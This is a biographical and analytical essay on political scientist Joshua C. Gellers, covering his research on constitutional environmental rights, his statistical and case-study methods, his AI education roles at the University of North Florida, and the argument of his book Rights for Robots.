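# Joshua C. Gellers: from environmental rights to rights for robots

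## Education, academic posts and research networks

Joshua C. Gellers is a political scientist at the University of North Florida, a public university in Jacksonville. He specializes in environmental law and politics, and his first book (2017) is about environmental rights in national constitutions. In his second, *Rights for Robots* (2020), he examines how much of the reasoning behind legal rights for animals and rivers applies to intelligent machines. He is part of debates about AI mainly because of that book.

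Gellers described his turn to robot rights in GNHRE's *Member Spotlight*, an interview with the Global Network for Human Rights and the Environment. He had noticed recent scholarship on the rights of nature and the growing number of strikingly human-like robots in popular culture. He wondered what follows for a machine that looks and acts like a person if a natural entity can be eligible for rights although nobody would mistake it for one. In *UNF expands AI footprint from the classroom to the community*, an article in the student newspaper UNF Spinnaker, he mentioned Sophia, a humanoid robot to which Saudi Arabia granted honorary citizenship. The summary of his talk in TEDxJacksonville's *Josh Gellers, PhD* states his view most broadly, saying that rights once expanded to include marginalized human groups and are now expanding to nonhumans, whether biological or artificial.

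Four terms recur throughout this work and are easily confused. A being has moral status if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whereas kicking a parked car wrongs, at most, its owner. An entity has legal personhood if the law treats it as able to hold rights or duties. Companies have legal personhood, and can own property and sue, though hardly anyone thinks a company can suffer. So an entity can be a legal person without any obvious moral status, and many animals have moral status without being legal persons.

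Gellers spent roughly the first decade of his career on constitutional environmental rights, which are human rights to a healthy or adequate environment set out in a national constitution. People hold these rights, and the environment benefits indirectly. He came to rights for robots through rights of nature, which belong to rivers, ecosystems or nature itself. In principle, rights of nature allow somebody to go to court on a river's behalf even if no human user of the river has lost anything.

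### Training

Gellers grew up in South Florida, where hurricanes were routine. He told GNHRE that they made him curious about how much human responses can change the damage. He majored in political science at the University of Florida, but a geography class introduced him to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs weather around the world, and he later did research with the professor. In *Local Folks*, a profile in the Jacksonville community paper Resident News, he recalled wanting to use what he was learning in macroeconomics to understand what was driving the environmental consequences.

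The University of North Florida's research profile dates Gellers's Florida BA to 2005, his Columbia University MA in Climate and Society to 2007, and his MA and PhD in political science from the University of California, Irvine, to 2009 and 2014. At Columbia, he also worked as a researcher for the Earth Institute, the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions and the Global Roundtable on Climate Change, according to Routledge's *Joshua C. Gellers*.

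A course and an article that Gellers encountered at Irvine set the direction of his next decade. Joseph DiMento's course on environmental law, Gellers says, showed him how useful law had been against some environmental problems and how badly it had struggled with others. The article, by the legal scholars James May and Erin Daly, introduced him to constitutional environmental rights. He immediately wondered why the US Constitution had none, and the question grew into a dissertation on why some countries adopt such rights while others do not, with fieldwork in Nepal and Sri Lanka.

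Gellers "flirted with law school", according to Resident News, before becoming a social scientist who studies law. His research reflects that choice, because he wanted to know why environmental clauses had been adopted, whereas lawyers usually want to know what they mean and whether a court will enforce them. He asked a similar question in an early article, published in 2011, which compared the United States, India and Japan to explain why their highest courts had relaxed the rules on standing, which determine who may bring a case, in environmental disputes. He concluded that access to the courts would probably keep widening as environmental issues became more international.

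During his doctoral years, Gellers was also a co-investigator on a one-year project on a microbial fuel cell for desalinating water, which began in August 2011, according to the university's profile. He was evidently willing to work with engineers well before his research turned to robots.

### Posts

Gellers told Resident News that he spent two years applying for more than 78 academic positions before the University of North Florida chose him from nearly 150 applicants. He started there as an assistant professor in 2014. In 2015 he was a visiting scholar in global environmental constitutionalism at Widener University's law school in Delaware, and in 2016-17 he returned to Sri Lanka as a Fulbright Scholar.

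His research at that time was on the environmental effects of foreign investment. It led to a study of environmental impact assessments for hydropower projects in Sri Lanka. He was finishing that study when he spoke to GNHRE, shortly after *Rights for Robots* came out. He said the work had made him aware of what foreign-funded development does to environments and communities.

In hindsight, two articles Gellers published in 2016 look like preparation for his later work, though neither is about robots. One evaluated crowdsourcing as a way for the public to help design the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN member states adopted for 2030. He thought the technology could widen participation, but concluded that the legitimacy of the result depends on how international institutions solicit and filter contributions. The other argued that environmental rights should also cover the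 air and conditions inside buildings. This was a modest extension of a right still held by humans, but he was already in the habit of asking where the boundary of an established right had come from.

Gellers has been a full professor since 2023, though many web pages, including OpenGlobalRights' *Joshua Gellers*, still list him as an associate professor. The University of North Florida's *UNF professor speaks on ‘Gross National Happiness’ in Bhutan* (2023) listed him as an associate professor in March of that year, when he had just returned from a law school conference. He had asked there how Bhutan's philosophy of development might make room for nonhumans affected by climate change. The university's *UNF hosts ‘Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which announced a panel on generative AI that November, listed him as a professor and two colleagues as associate professors. His promotion most likely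 took effect when the new academic year began.

His administrative work has since moved toward AI. In June 2025 the university appointed him its first Faculty Fellow for Artificial Intelligence, for 2025-26. He was also about to become director of its Digital Humanities Institute. The University of North Florida's *Josh Gellers named first faculty fellow for artificial intelligence at UNF* (2025) lists his duties as writing an action plan for AI literacy across the disciplines, guiding the training of teaching staff, helping to develop new courses for students, and overseeing a certificate for the general public. Gellers described himself to the Spinnaker as a "node between all the stakeholders on campus". His work with faculty, he said, was less about the tools than about big questions, such as whether generative AI belongs in a given classroom, and it included sample wording for a syllabus.

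The fellowship's most visible product is the public certificate, AI for Work and Life. The university opened registration on September 8, 2025, for the eight-week online course, which was to begin on September 25. The course carries no academic credit and assumes no prior experience. According to the University of North Florida's *UNF’s new AI for Work and Life online certificate is free* (2025), anyone who finished by the end of the year received the certificate, normally $249, for free. The modules start with what generative AI is, then cover prompt writing and AI's effects on various industries, and finish with ethics and governance. Gellers had told the Spinnaker that the course would be a "gentle entry point" and would also cover the technology's environmental harms.

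By December, the University of North Florida's *AI for Work and Life* (2025) reported more than 47,000 registrations and nearly 19,500 certificates, or about two certificates for every five people who had signed up. Free open courses usually have a much lower completion rate. The counts are the university's own, and a certificate shows that someone completed the modules but doesn't show whether their work changed.

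In February 2026 the University of North Florida made Gellers dean of Professional and Lifelong Learning, the division that offers the certificate and its other non-credit programmes. The university's announcement, *Josh Gellers appointed as Professional and Lifelong Learning dean* (2026), gives a figure of over 48,000 registrations for the certificate, from 150 countries. He kept his professorship and his role at the institute. None of this work, including teaching people to write better prompts, depends on his views about whether machines can hold rights.

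Jax Today's *Josh Gellers* lists him as a subject matter expert to Jacksonville's Special Committee on Resiliency and a member of the resilience subcommittee in Mayor Donna Deegan's transition. He also sits on the city's Data Advisory Committee and its Environmental Protection Board, which takes action against polluters. The board gave him an award for handling his neighbourhood's response to a persistent chemical smell, and he later joined it.

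### Research networks and editing

His longest-running outside affiliation is with the Earth System Governance Project, an international network of researchers who study how societies steer their effects on the planet's interlinked natural systems. A scientific steering committee directs the project and invites a small lead faculty to take charge of particular research problems. Senior research fellows and research fellows rank below the lead faculty and make up most of the membership. The project's *Meet the network* reports a total of over 500 research fellows and a 2021 intake of 60 fellows from 26 countries, including seven senior fellows.

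This kind of fellowship is an affiliation, and fellows keep their own jobs and projects. The project describes research fellows as early to mid-career scientists who want to link their research to its wider themes. They collaborate, debate ideas and share news of events and openings. Gellers was a research fellow around the time of his Fulbright, and the university still described him as one in 2025, although he was by then a full professor.

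What he got from the network, at least on paper, was an outlet. Its journal, also called *Earth System Governance*, published his article on the legal status of nonhumans, which refines part of the argument of *Rights for Robots*. He later edited a special issue of the journal on AI and digitalization. In December 2022 it carried Gellers's *Emerging technologies and earth system governance in the anthropocene* (2022), an editorial that seems to have introduced that issue. (The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the present age, in which human activity shapes the Earth's systems.)

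The special issue's subject is only loosely related to robot rights. A scholar of environmental governance can treat AI as a tool, or as a new source of trouble, without asking whether a machine has moral status, and Gellers has thought a good deal about AI in this way. In the GNHRE interview, he listed topics he might take up next, including marine robots in conservation, AI in the service of the Sustainable Development Goals, technologies that might improve public participation in environmental decisions, and environmental misinformation on social media. Readers who know him only from *Rights for Robots* tend to miss this side of his work, which probably explains better than the book does why environmental lawyers ask him to do editorial work.

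The Global Network for Human Rights and the Environment (GNHRE) brings together people who work on human rights law and environmental protection. Gellers has served on its core team and, in that role, circulated the invitation to its first online school, run jointly with the United Nations Environment Programme (Gellers, 2021, *GNHRE-UNEP Summer/Winter School*). Over five days in June 2021, more than 30 scholars and practitioners taught 14 classes. The subjects included decolonisation, children as political actors, human rights at sea and artificial intelligence, which was not an obvious subject for such a network in 2021.

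Gellers told the network he hoped his book would get scholars of AI, animal rights, environmental ethics, environmental law and moral philosophy to talk to one another more. He thought AI ethics should take environmental ethics seriously, and that human rights should be approached with more humility toward non-Western worldviews. He had found international relations, the field he came from, "intellectually stale" and more focused on methods than on good questions.

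His AI affiliations are newer. He is an expert with the Global AI Ethics Institute and belongs to a working group on human-robot interaction and governance at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that writes many of the technical standards manufacturers follow. The speaker biography in ASU+GSV Summit's *Josh Gellers* lists both affiliations and two books in preparation. He is co-editing one for Oxford University Press's AI in Society series and another, on AI and environmental law, for the academic publisher Edward Elgar.

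## Why some constitutions contain environmental rights

Only Yugoslavia and Portugal had a constitutional environmental right when Sri Lanka adopted a new constitution in 1978, as Gellers noted in a conference paper, *A Rose by any Other Name*. By 2010 about 72 countries had one, according to *Procedural Environmental Rights and Environmental Justice* (2015), a working paper by Gellers and the economist Christopher Jeffords. In his dissertation, *Global Norms and Green Constitutions* (2014), Gellers tried to explain why countries that differed in size, wealth, politics and location had written such similar clauses. He returned to the question in a book, *The Global Emergence of Constitutional Environmental Rights* (2017).

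For the statistical work, Gellers counted a constitution as containing an environmental right only if it gave individuals a legally enforceable right to an environment of a certain quality, which is a substantive right. This definition excludes procedural rights, such as an Albanian citizen's right to be informed about the state of the environment, and clauses that only instruct the government to protect nature. Sri Lanka has had a clause of the latter kind since 1978, so Gellers counted it as a country without the right.

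### Two explanations

One possible explanation is that governments act out of material self-interest. They add environmental rights when they expect to gain power or wealth from them, for instance by pleasing aid donors, and leave them out when enforcement looks expensive. If so, adoption should depend on the costs and benefits each country faces.

World society theory, a sociological theory, holds that governments learn from international society what a modern state is supposed to look like. Models for schools, ministries and constitutions spread through treaties, UN conferences, foreign advisers and campaign groups, and people drafting a new constitution draw on whatever models are current. As a result, countries in very different circumstances can end up with similar texts, and a government may adopt a clause it has little means of carrying out. Gellers begins his book with a night-time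 taxi ride through Kathmandu, past rubble and heaps of rubbish. Nepal had recently written environmental rights into its constitution.

Gellers's "world cultural framework" combines world society theory with ideas from international relations and constitutional design. He argues that international norms limit what drafters feel able to leave out of a constitution. These norms also change what officials think a state is for, so that they come to see environmental protection as one of its normal functions. He rejects the idea that environmental rights spread because of calculations about power or wealth.

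### The statistical test

In his dissertation, Gellers tests these ideas with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. He uses it to study how long countries go before adopting a constitutional environmental right. The data cover UN-recognized countries from 1983 to 2010, with six explanatory variables. In a standard analysis of this type, a country stays in the data until it adopts the right. If it has not done so by the final year, all its years without the right still count, whereas a simple comparison of average waiting times would have to discard them.

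The quantity to explain is the hazard, roughly the chance that a country adopts the right in a given year if it has not done so already. In the Cox model, the version Gellers used, the hazard is

h(t | x) = h₀(t) exp(βx)

Here x is a country's score on an explanatory variable, and β is its estimated weight. The baseline hazard, h₀(t), is the hazard in year t for a country with a score of zero. With six variables, βx becomes a sum of six terms. A one-point rise in x multiplies the hazard by exp(β), which is called the hazard ratio. A ratio above 1 means earlier adoption, a ratio below 1 means later adoption, and a ratio of 1 means no relationship.

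Suppose, as an invented example, that β for democracy is 0.08 and democracy is measured from −10 (strong autocracy) to 10 (strong democracy). Each extra point multiplies the hazard by exp(0.08), or about 1.08. If two countries differ only in that one is five points more democratic, its hazard is exp(0.4), or about 1.49, times the other's. If the less democratic country has a 2% chance of adopting environmental rights each year, the more democratic one has a chance of about 3%. Over ten years, their chances are roughly 18% and 26%.

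The method estimates β without estimating the baseline at all. Whenever a country adopts the right, the method compares it with every country that could have adopted at that moment. The probability that the adopter is country i, given that one of them adopts, is

exp(βxᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the countries still without the right, including country i. The best estimate of β is the value that makes the product of these probabilities, across all adoptions, as large as possible. The baseline would appear in both the top and the bottom of each fraction, so it cancels.

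This is convenient, but it limits how well the test can answer Gellers's question. Anything that affects all countries equally in a given year, such as a UN summit or a general rise in environmental concern, is part of the baseline and cancels with it. The test can therefore establish only whether countries with closer ties to international society adopted environmental rights earlier than others, not whether a worldwide norm caused the overall rise in adoptions. This makes it a more indirect test of world society theory than it might seem.

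Gellers found five significant factors: level of democracy, protection of civil liberties, international civil society influence, GDP per capita and population density. He measured civil society influence by counting the international non-governmental organizations with members in the country that year. Regional influence, evidently the sixth variable, was not significant. He had also found in an earlier article, *Greening constitutions with environmental rights* (2012), that adoption by one state did not make adoption by others in its region more likely. Simple imitation of neighbours looks like a poor explanation, but this result is consistent with world society theory, because the models it describes circulate globally.

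Gellers took the five factors as evidence that norms matter more than material calculation. Democracy, civil liberties and international organizations fit that reading well. GDP per capita and population density fit it less obviously and could reasonably support the material explanation, because richer countries can better afford enforcement and crowded ones may have more pollution to worry about.

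The findings also shifted between publications. Gellers published the global test as *Explaining the emergence of constitutional environmental rights* (2015). Gellers and Jeffords's summary of that article lists international civil society organizations, past human rights performance and democracy as the significant factors, and does not mention GDP per capita or population density. This shorter list suits his thesis better. The dissertation's overall conclusion emphasizes domestic political conditions and the historical period in which a country writes its constitution, while the book opens with the bolder thesis that international norms are "compelling" states to adopt the rights. His case studies support the dissertation's more cautious conclusion.

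### Nepal and Sri Lanka

A regression can show that international organizations and environmental rights tend to go together, but not what happened while people were drafting a constitution. Gellers therefore looked for two similar countries, only one of which had adopted an environmental right. He chose a cut-off for each of the five significant variables and recorded whether each country was above or below it in each year. Nepal, which had adopted the right, and Sri Lanka matched on all five around the time of a new or draft constitution.

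The matching was coarse. The cut-off for GDP per capita was $6,449, so countries at $500 and $6,000 would count as equally poor. Gellers calls the cut-offs means in one place and medians in another, but the civil liberties cut-off must be a mean, because it is 3.64 on a scale that uses only whole numbers. The difference matters for income because a few very rich countries would pull a mean up and leave most countries in the "poor" group.

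Timing is a bigger problem for the comparison between Nepal and Sri Lanka. Nepal's interim constitution dates from 2007. Sri Lanka's dates from 1978, five years before the statistical data begin, and the failed attempt to replace it was in 2000. If international norms matter, a constitution written in 2007 should be more likely to contain an environmental right than one written in 1978, even if the two countries are otherwise similar.

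Gellers interviewed eight people for the Nepali case, which he describes in *Environmental Constitutionalism in South Asia* (2015). Nepal was emerging from a ten-year civil war, and a committee under a judge, Laxman Prasad Aryal, was drafting an interim constitution. In July 2006 six international organizations, including the World Wildlife Fund and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, wrote to Aryal recommending four kinds of provision related to environmental rights. Aryal later promoted environmental rights to members of the assembly responsible for the permanent constitution. Some interviewees thought civil society groups had also helped make ordinary Nepalis aware of environmental problems.

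Litigation had helped prepare the way for a constitutional environmental right in Nepal. In a 1995 case against Godavari Marble Industries, a quarrying company, Nepal's Supreme Court treated a clean environment as part of the right to life. The lawyer M. C. Mehta had already won a similar argument in India, where the Supreme Court applied the right to life to a gas leak. India's example may have influenced Nepal, but the statistical test would have missed this because it counts new constitutional rights in neighbouring countries, and India's judges had derived an environmental right from an existing clause.

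World society theory predicts contacts like the letter to Aryal. Gellers nonetheless concluded that domestic political conditions and structures directly explained both countries' outcomes, with the international climate of opinion as an indirect factor.

For Sri Lanka, Gellers interviewed seven people who worked in fields such as law, diplomacy and government administration. He did the interviews over six days in the spring of 2013, and they averaged just under 23 minutes. None of the interviewees had drafted the 1978 constitution, and only one had played an important part in proposing rights for the 2000 draft. Gellers supplemented the interviews with legal scholarship and called his explanations tentative.

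Sri Lanka's 1978 constitution omitted an environmental right for fairly clear reasons. The governing United National Party wanted political stability and rapid modernization, and it prioritized civil and political rights over social and economic ones. The drafters' models included the French constitution, the American Bill of Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, none of which then contained an environmental right. The drafters even dropped the right to life that the 1972 constitution had contained.

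By 2000 the idea of a constitutional right to a healthy environment was familiar, and Sri Lankans had asked for one. In 1997 a working group convened by the Law & Society Trust, a research and advocacy organization in Colombo, proposed a right to a clean and healthy environment. The government's next draft omitted that right but included a right to life, a state duty to protect the environment and a citizen's duty to conserve its riches. The 2000 version extended the citizen's duty to valuing "all forms of life". Parliament rejected the whole draft. A proposed bill of rights in 2008 included an explicit right to an adequate environment, for the benefit of present and future generations, but it never became law either.

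Gellers tried to separate the causes by asking, for each condition, whether Sri Lanka would still have lacked the right without it. He judged three conditions especially influential in the later period: arguments about how much power to devolve from the central government dominated constitutional reform, the country already had extensive environmental law, and its courts were willing to hear environmental cases. This method organizes the evidence sensibly, but it relies on his judgement about events that never happened. For example, he thought a stronger environmental lobby might well have made no difference, which is in some tension with a statistical model in which international civil society matters.

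Sri Lanka's constitution had no explicit environmental right, but the courts provided part of that protection. In a 1992 case the Supreme Court let an environmental organization bring a claim that the government had violated fundamental rights. In 2000 it assessed an agreement to mine phosphate at Eppawala against international declarations on the environment. In 2007 it held that the constitutional right to equal protection inherently includes a right to a clean environment. By then litigants could obtain something close to an explicit environmental right, which made a campaign to add one to the constitution less urgent.

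Sri Lanka's environmental law was weakly enforced. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that noise from a mosque's loudspeakers violated the right to equal protection, but the noise reportedly continued despite the court's order. Gellers cites an estimate that two-thirds of polluting industries operated without a licence. He deliberately analysed which laws existed and set aside how well they worked, so his explanation depends on Sri Lankans having thought the existing law adequate, at least on paper.

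### Does the kind of right matter?

Gellers's test of adoption counted only substantive rights, but substantive and procedural rights are harder to separate in practice. A right to clean air is of limited use to someone who can't find out what is in the air or take the polluter to court.

In their working paper, Gellers and Jeffords examined what procedural rights add to substantive ones. They argued that participation has value of its own, because people gain confidence and political skill by taking part. This was a reply to earlier critics, who had asked whether procedural rights are worth having if they don't improve the environment. Gellers and Jeffords also argued that environmental justice includes a say in decisions as well as a fair distribution of pollution.

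Their statistical test included both kinds of right in one equation:

Y = β₀ + γS + δR + θSR + error

S is 1 if a country's constitution contains a substantive right and 0 if it doesn't. R is coded the same way for one procedural right, to information, participation or justice. Y is an outcome one year later, either access to improved water or sanitation, or carbon dioxide emissions per person. A procedural right is associated with a difference in Y of δ in a country without a substantive right and δ + θ in a country with one. The data covered 214 countries in 2009 and 2010, but most calculations included fewer than 190 because some figures were missing.

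In countries with a right to environmental information, access to water was 4.4 percentage points higher in cities and 13.4 points higher in the countryside. A right to participation had no significant relationship with any of the outcomes, and the results for a right of access to justice were mixed. Substantive rights were associated with lower emissions but also, oddly, with rural water access 9.4 points lower.

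The evidence does not establish that a right to information brings clean water. Only 19 countries had such a right, and some of them, such as Norway and France, have near-universal access to water for other reasons. The published equations did not control for income, and Gellers and Jeffords compared their method to a simple test of differences between averages. They suspected that missing variables explained the odd result for substantive rights, which weakened and in some cases reversed when they added controls. In the journal version, *Toward environmental democracy* (2018), they controlled for the extent of democracy and still found a positive association, especially for information. Access to water is also a strange measure for their argument, since it indicates little about who had a say in decisions.

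The results don't show how sharply procedural and substantive rights can be separated. The two kinds of right were associated with different outcomes, which is a reason to treat them separately. But 13 of the 19 countries with a right to information also had a substantive right, as did 14 of the 16 with a right to justice, so there are few cases of a procedural right alone. The θ term also allows one kind of right to work differently when the other is present. Gellers's own categories have changed too. His book lists procedural, substantive and solidarity rights as three forms, whereas *Enviro Rights Map* treats "solidarity" and "substantive" as two names for one form.

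The map is a free website that catalogues these provisions around the world, along with statements of public policy and rights to water. Gellers developed it with James May and Erin Daly, whose article had introduced him to the subject. May later drew on it for *Constitutional Environmental Rights* (2021), a country-by-country list of the clauses.

Gellers's other work on environmental governance also concerns procedure. His study of crowdsourcing in the UN development goals was about who gets to contribute to a decision. His later research in Sri Lanka was about hydropower assessments, which are supposed to inform the public before building starts. He had already learned of weaknesses in such assessments during his doctoral research. Sri Lankan rules gave the public 30 days to review them, but Gellers cited a 2008 finding that the assessments generally failed to convey meaningful information.

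### Recognition since the book

International recognition of environmental rights has grown quickly since 2017. The UN Human Rights Council recognized a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in October 2021. The General Assembly did the same in July 2022, by 161 votes to none with eight abstentions. Neither resolution is binding. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, in its advisory opinion on climate change, described the right as essential to the enjoyment of other human rights.

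National law is less uniform. James May's *The Case for Environmental Human Rights* (2021) found that environmental rights had gained some recognition in about half the world, but that few of the highest courts had ruled on them and there was little evidence that recognition improves the environment. Nepal kept the right in its permanent constitution of 2015. The US Constitution still has no environmental right, an omission that first puzzled Gellers as a student. Several state constitutions do have one, including those of Pennsylvania, Montana and New York.

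## From the rights of rivers to the rights of robots

Gellers came to study robots by asking what rights for rivers might imply for machines that look and act like people. He told GNHRE that, as a political scientist who "dabbles in law", he had never imagined writing a book about robots. Along the way he realized he had taken on a larger subject, the moral and legal status of nonhumans in general.

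If a river can hold rights without resembling a human, its rights must have some other basis, and having a face does not strengthen a robot's case. The comparison with rivers supports rights for robots only if that basis also applies to machines. Gellers therefore needed to explain what it might be.

### Earth system law

Part of his answer came from colleagues in environmental governance. In *Earth system law* (2019), Kotzé and Kim called for an overarching kind of law that would cover more than environmental law does. Kotzé, Kim, Gellers and six others explained the reasoning in a follow-up, *Earth system law* (2021). Lawmakers have generally written rules about who may use a resource on the assumption that the climate and ecosystems would stay much as they were. Lawyers have also split their subject into specialisms, so a rule that eases one problem can worsen another. For example, replacing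 petrol with biofuels may cut greenhouse gas emissions but pollute water with nutrients and make it scarcer.

Kotzé and colleagues describe earth system law as a new way of thinking about what law is for, though it could eventually become a body of law. It treats human societies and the planet as a single system. Kotzé and colleagues want lawyers to consider nonhumans and people not yet born, as well as living people.

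In *Earth system law and the legal status of non-humans in the Anthropocene*, Gellers (2020) extended this idea to machines. He compared rights-of-nature cases from Ecuador, Colombia and India and concluded that "artefactual" (human-made) nonhumans should also be eligible for legal rights. He considered this necessary for justice under earth system law.

Earth system law allows that conclusion but gives little reason to accept it. A coal-fired power station affects the planet far more than a companion robot does, and nobody infers that the power station should have rights. The argument for robot rights therefore needs another basis, which Gellers tried to supply in the book.

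### How he researched the book

*Rights for Robots* (Gellers 2021) combines philosophical analysis, a comparison of court cases about animals and nature, and interviews with robotics experts. (The book came out in 2020 but is dated 2021.) Gellers interviewed six people from universities and companies in Tokyo during two weeks in August 2019, and two more experts answered his questions by email. He was wary of drawing firm conclusions from so few people and so short a stay. Interviews with about as many people provided a large part of the evidence in his Sri Lankan case study, but in *Rights for Robots* they mostly illustrate points he makes on other grounds.

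Gellers narrowed the question from whether robots can have rights to when some robots might qualify for moral or legal rights. He defines a robot as a nonhuman mechanical entity that runs on some form of AI, so the term covers industrial machines as well as humanoids. The philosopher David Gunkel uses the term "machine question" for the underlying problem of whether, and to what extent, intelligent machines deserve moral or legal consideration.

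Philosophers mostly explain an entity's status in one of two ways. On the properties approach, status depends on traits the entity has, such as consciousness. On the relational approach, which Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh developed for robots, it depends on how others relate to the entity and on its place in a community. Gellers favours the relational approach but thinks it can't work without properties.

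### Properties and relations

Gellers tests six properties, starting with consciousness. He objects to it because scholars disagree about what it is and nobody can look directly into another being's mind. Two interviewees were doubtful about conscious robots. Takayuki Kanda said that AI was "still struggling to identify objects", which is much less true now. Yoshikazu Kanamiya said that it was hard to discuss whether a robot could be conscious without an appropriate model of consciousness, which is still lacking.

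Sentience, the capacity to suffer or feel enjoyment, requires consciousness and so has the same problem. Gellers also cites Steven Wise, an American animal rights lawyer, who argued that common-law judges will accept autonomy, but not sentience, as sufficient for legal personhood. However, Kant used "autonomy" to mean governing oneself by moral laws arrived at through reason, while in discussions of AI it may mean only that a machine acts without an operator.

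Intentionality is the mind's capacity to be directed at things in the world, and it comes in degrees. Gellers's examples are a potted plant growing toward the light, his dog Shiva jumping onto her kennel to get a toy, a computer opponent in a video game, and a young woman studying for an exam. Intelligence has no agreed definition. Dignity is the least promising property for robots because people usually reserve it for humans, though Gellers considers their reasons circular. He notes that whichever ability one chooses, some humans, such as infants, lack it and still have rights.

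These are good reasons not to make any single property a legal test, but weaker reasons for thinking that properties don't settle moral status. If a robot could suffer, its suffering would presumably matter even if nobody could detect it. Gellers shows that people can't apply the test reliably, which is a serious problem for a judge but doesn't prove that the test is wrong.

He then considers three relational mechanisms, which are ways an entity can gain status through its dealings with others. The most practical is societal need, where lawmakers or judges treat something as a person to solve a problem. American law has long done this with companies and ships. But courts tend to act only after the damage has begun, and unelected judges who redefine personhood risk being accused of overriding the public.

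Anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human traits in other things, appears in nearly every culture. In one experiment that Gellers cites, people showed more empathy toward a robot with a physical body than toward one without. But some people anthropomorphize much more readily than others. A robot that looks almost human can also repel people, an effect the roboticist Masahiro Mori named the uncanny valley. A rule based on this tendency would favour humanoids over machines that look nothing like us.

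Gellers finds kinship more promising. In Māori thought, spirits inhabit animals, plants and land, and people and their environment have duties to nurture each other. In the Lakota worldview, nonliving things may be conscious because of the spirits in them and the raw materials they contain. Gellers concedes that legal jurisdictions don't match cultural boundaries, so a judge may not know whose idea of kinship to apply. Judges from outside these traditions may also fall back on human-centred habits.

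*Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (2021) raises a more basic doubt, that human chauvinism may survive in a different form if robots have moral standing because of how humans relate to them. Gellers tries to avoid this by counting relations among all the entities present, human or not. But in his examples, nearly all the relations are ones that people initiate.

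### Why legal status is easier to settle

People can sue a ship without deciding whether it has feelings. Gellers concludes from examples like this that legal status is easier to settle than moral status. In principle, a legal system can recognize any nonhuman if doing so serves a social goal. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (2022) draws a similar distinction between claims that robots deserve recognition because of what they are and claims that new technology requires changing the law to preserve established values.

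Two of the cases in his book show how far judges will go and how easily other judges can stop them. In March 2017 the High Court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons. Gellers interprets the ruling as a response to societal need, since the rivers matter greatly to the Hindu faith and to the well-being of nearby communities. The state government appealed, partly because it was unclear who would be liable for flood damage, and India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

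Chucho was a spectacled bear in a Colombian zoo. In July 2017 Luis Armando Tolosa, a Supreme Court judge, granted him habeas corpus, a remedy against unlawful detention. The ruling was part of a wider effort to protect the survival of species. Tolosa wrote of a "nature–subject couplet", meaning the union of a legal subject and its environment. Another chamber of the same court overturned the decision within weeks. In January 2020 Colombia's Constitutional Court also ruled against the bear, reasoning that habeas corpus protects human liberty.

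The two rulings show that judges can imagine an animal or a river having rights, but they are poor evidence that such rights last. The Whanganui River in New Zealand, by contrast, has kept the legal personhood that parliament granted it in 2017. This difference fits Gellers's worry about unelected judges and suggests that rights for robots would be more secure if they came from a legislature.

### The framework and the ethic

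Gellers thinks a rights-holder need not be able to owe duties in return, because infants have rights without duties. Philosophers distinguish moral agents, who can be held responsible for what they do, from moral patients, whom others can wrong. A robot might be a moral patient without being a moral agent.

His "multi-spectral framework" links four kinds of personhood to the considerations that count toward each.

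| Kind of personhood | What counts toward it |
|---|---|
| Psychological | Mentality: consciousness, intentionality and sentience |
| Moral | Autonomy: intelligence, rationality, responsibility and will |
| Legal | Capacity to hold rights, burdens and entitlements; utility, or the practical reasons for granting personhood |
| Relational | Contextuality, or how the entity fits into its social and ecological surroundings; physicality, or its materials and how it appears to others |

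Every consideration is a matter of degree, and its weight can vary with the setting. There are no minimum requirements. The kinds of personhood also influence one another, so relational personhood affects a robot's chances of moral personhood.

To use the framework, one works through six questions, in no fixed order:

1. Is the inquiry about psychological or moral personhood, or about legal personhood?
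2. What properties does the entity appear to have, in the eyes of those dealing with it?
3. How much does each property matter in this setting?
4. What relations hold between the parties, and between them and their environment?
5. How far do the relevant social and ecological contexts extend?
6. Given all this, what conduct is permissible?

The sixth question requires a moral standard, and Gellers proposes a "critical environmental ethic". It rejects a sharp division between nature and human society and extends concern to every vulnerable body in a shared ecology. It is open to Indigenous ideas and takes account of inequality and power. Gellers adapts a maxim of the American conservationist Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by whether they preserved the integrity, stability and beauty of the living community. For Gellers, a thing is right when it tends to bring inclusion, compassion and resilience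 to all who are present.

Gellers is ambivalent about rights. He regards them as a largely Western and human-centred tool that has failed but that people might still remake. Of the options he lists, he considers constitutional environmental rights, the subject of his 2017 book, arguably the most transformative and also the least innovative.

Kamil Mamak, a criminal law scholar at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, reviewed *Rights for Robots* (2021) in the journal Science and Engineering Ethics. In a separate paper, *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* (2021), Mamak asked which should be saved if only one can be. Current law puts human life first, and someone who hesitates to sacrifice a robot for a person could be committing a crime. Mamak found the answer unclear under non-anthropocentric ethics such as Gellers's, which he took to treat all vulnerable entities as radically equal.

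That reading goes slightly too far. Gellers writes of "radical equality" when comparing Western and non-Western systems of thought, and he calls his ethic "ecocentric-anthropic" because humans have a special obligation to protect the whole. But that obligation doesn't determine whose interests come first, and he rejects the hierarchies that would normally do so. He also argues that the philosopher Luciano Floridi's information ethics, which counts all morally significant entities as forms of information, includes too much and so creates troubling conflicts of interest. Gellers's own ethic is narrower but open to a similar objection.

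### Fi-Do and Pat

Gellers tries out the framework on an imaginary robot dog. An elderly woman who lives alone buys it and names it Fi-Do, short for "Fidelity-to-Dog". She has lost much of her sight to cataracts, but she hears well, talks to Fi-Do all day and cheers up when it barks back or settles beside her on the couch. While she is out shopping, a burglar steals several valuables, including the charging station. Fi-Do runs down and she can't restart it. The example raises the question of whether Fi-Do has rights and whether the burglar violated them.

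Under a simple sentience test, Fi-Do would not qualify for moral personhood, because the robot feels nothing. Gellers instead starts with its relationship to the woman, who has named it and feels close to it. She hears it yelp when it bumps into a wall, so its simulated sentience may mean more to her than any appearance of intentions. He also considers the wider setting, imagining a society whose religious beliefs give dogs and technology special spiritual value. Two other factors are Fi-Do's vulnerability, since it depends on others for power, and its role as companion to a visually impaired person.

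Gellers then considers legal personhood in terms of capacity and utility. Letting Fi-Do be a party to a claim might deter burglars from depriving elderly people of their companions, or encourage people to treat robotic and live animals more humanely. Legislators or judges could then specify its rights.

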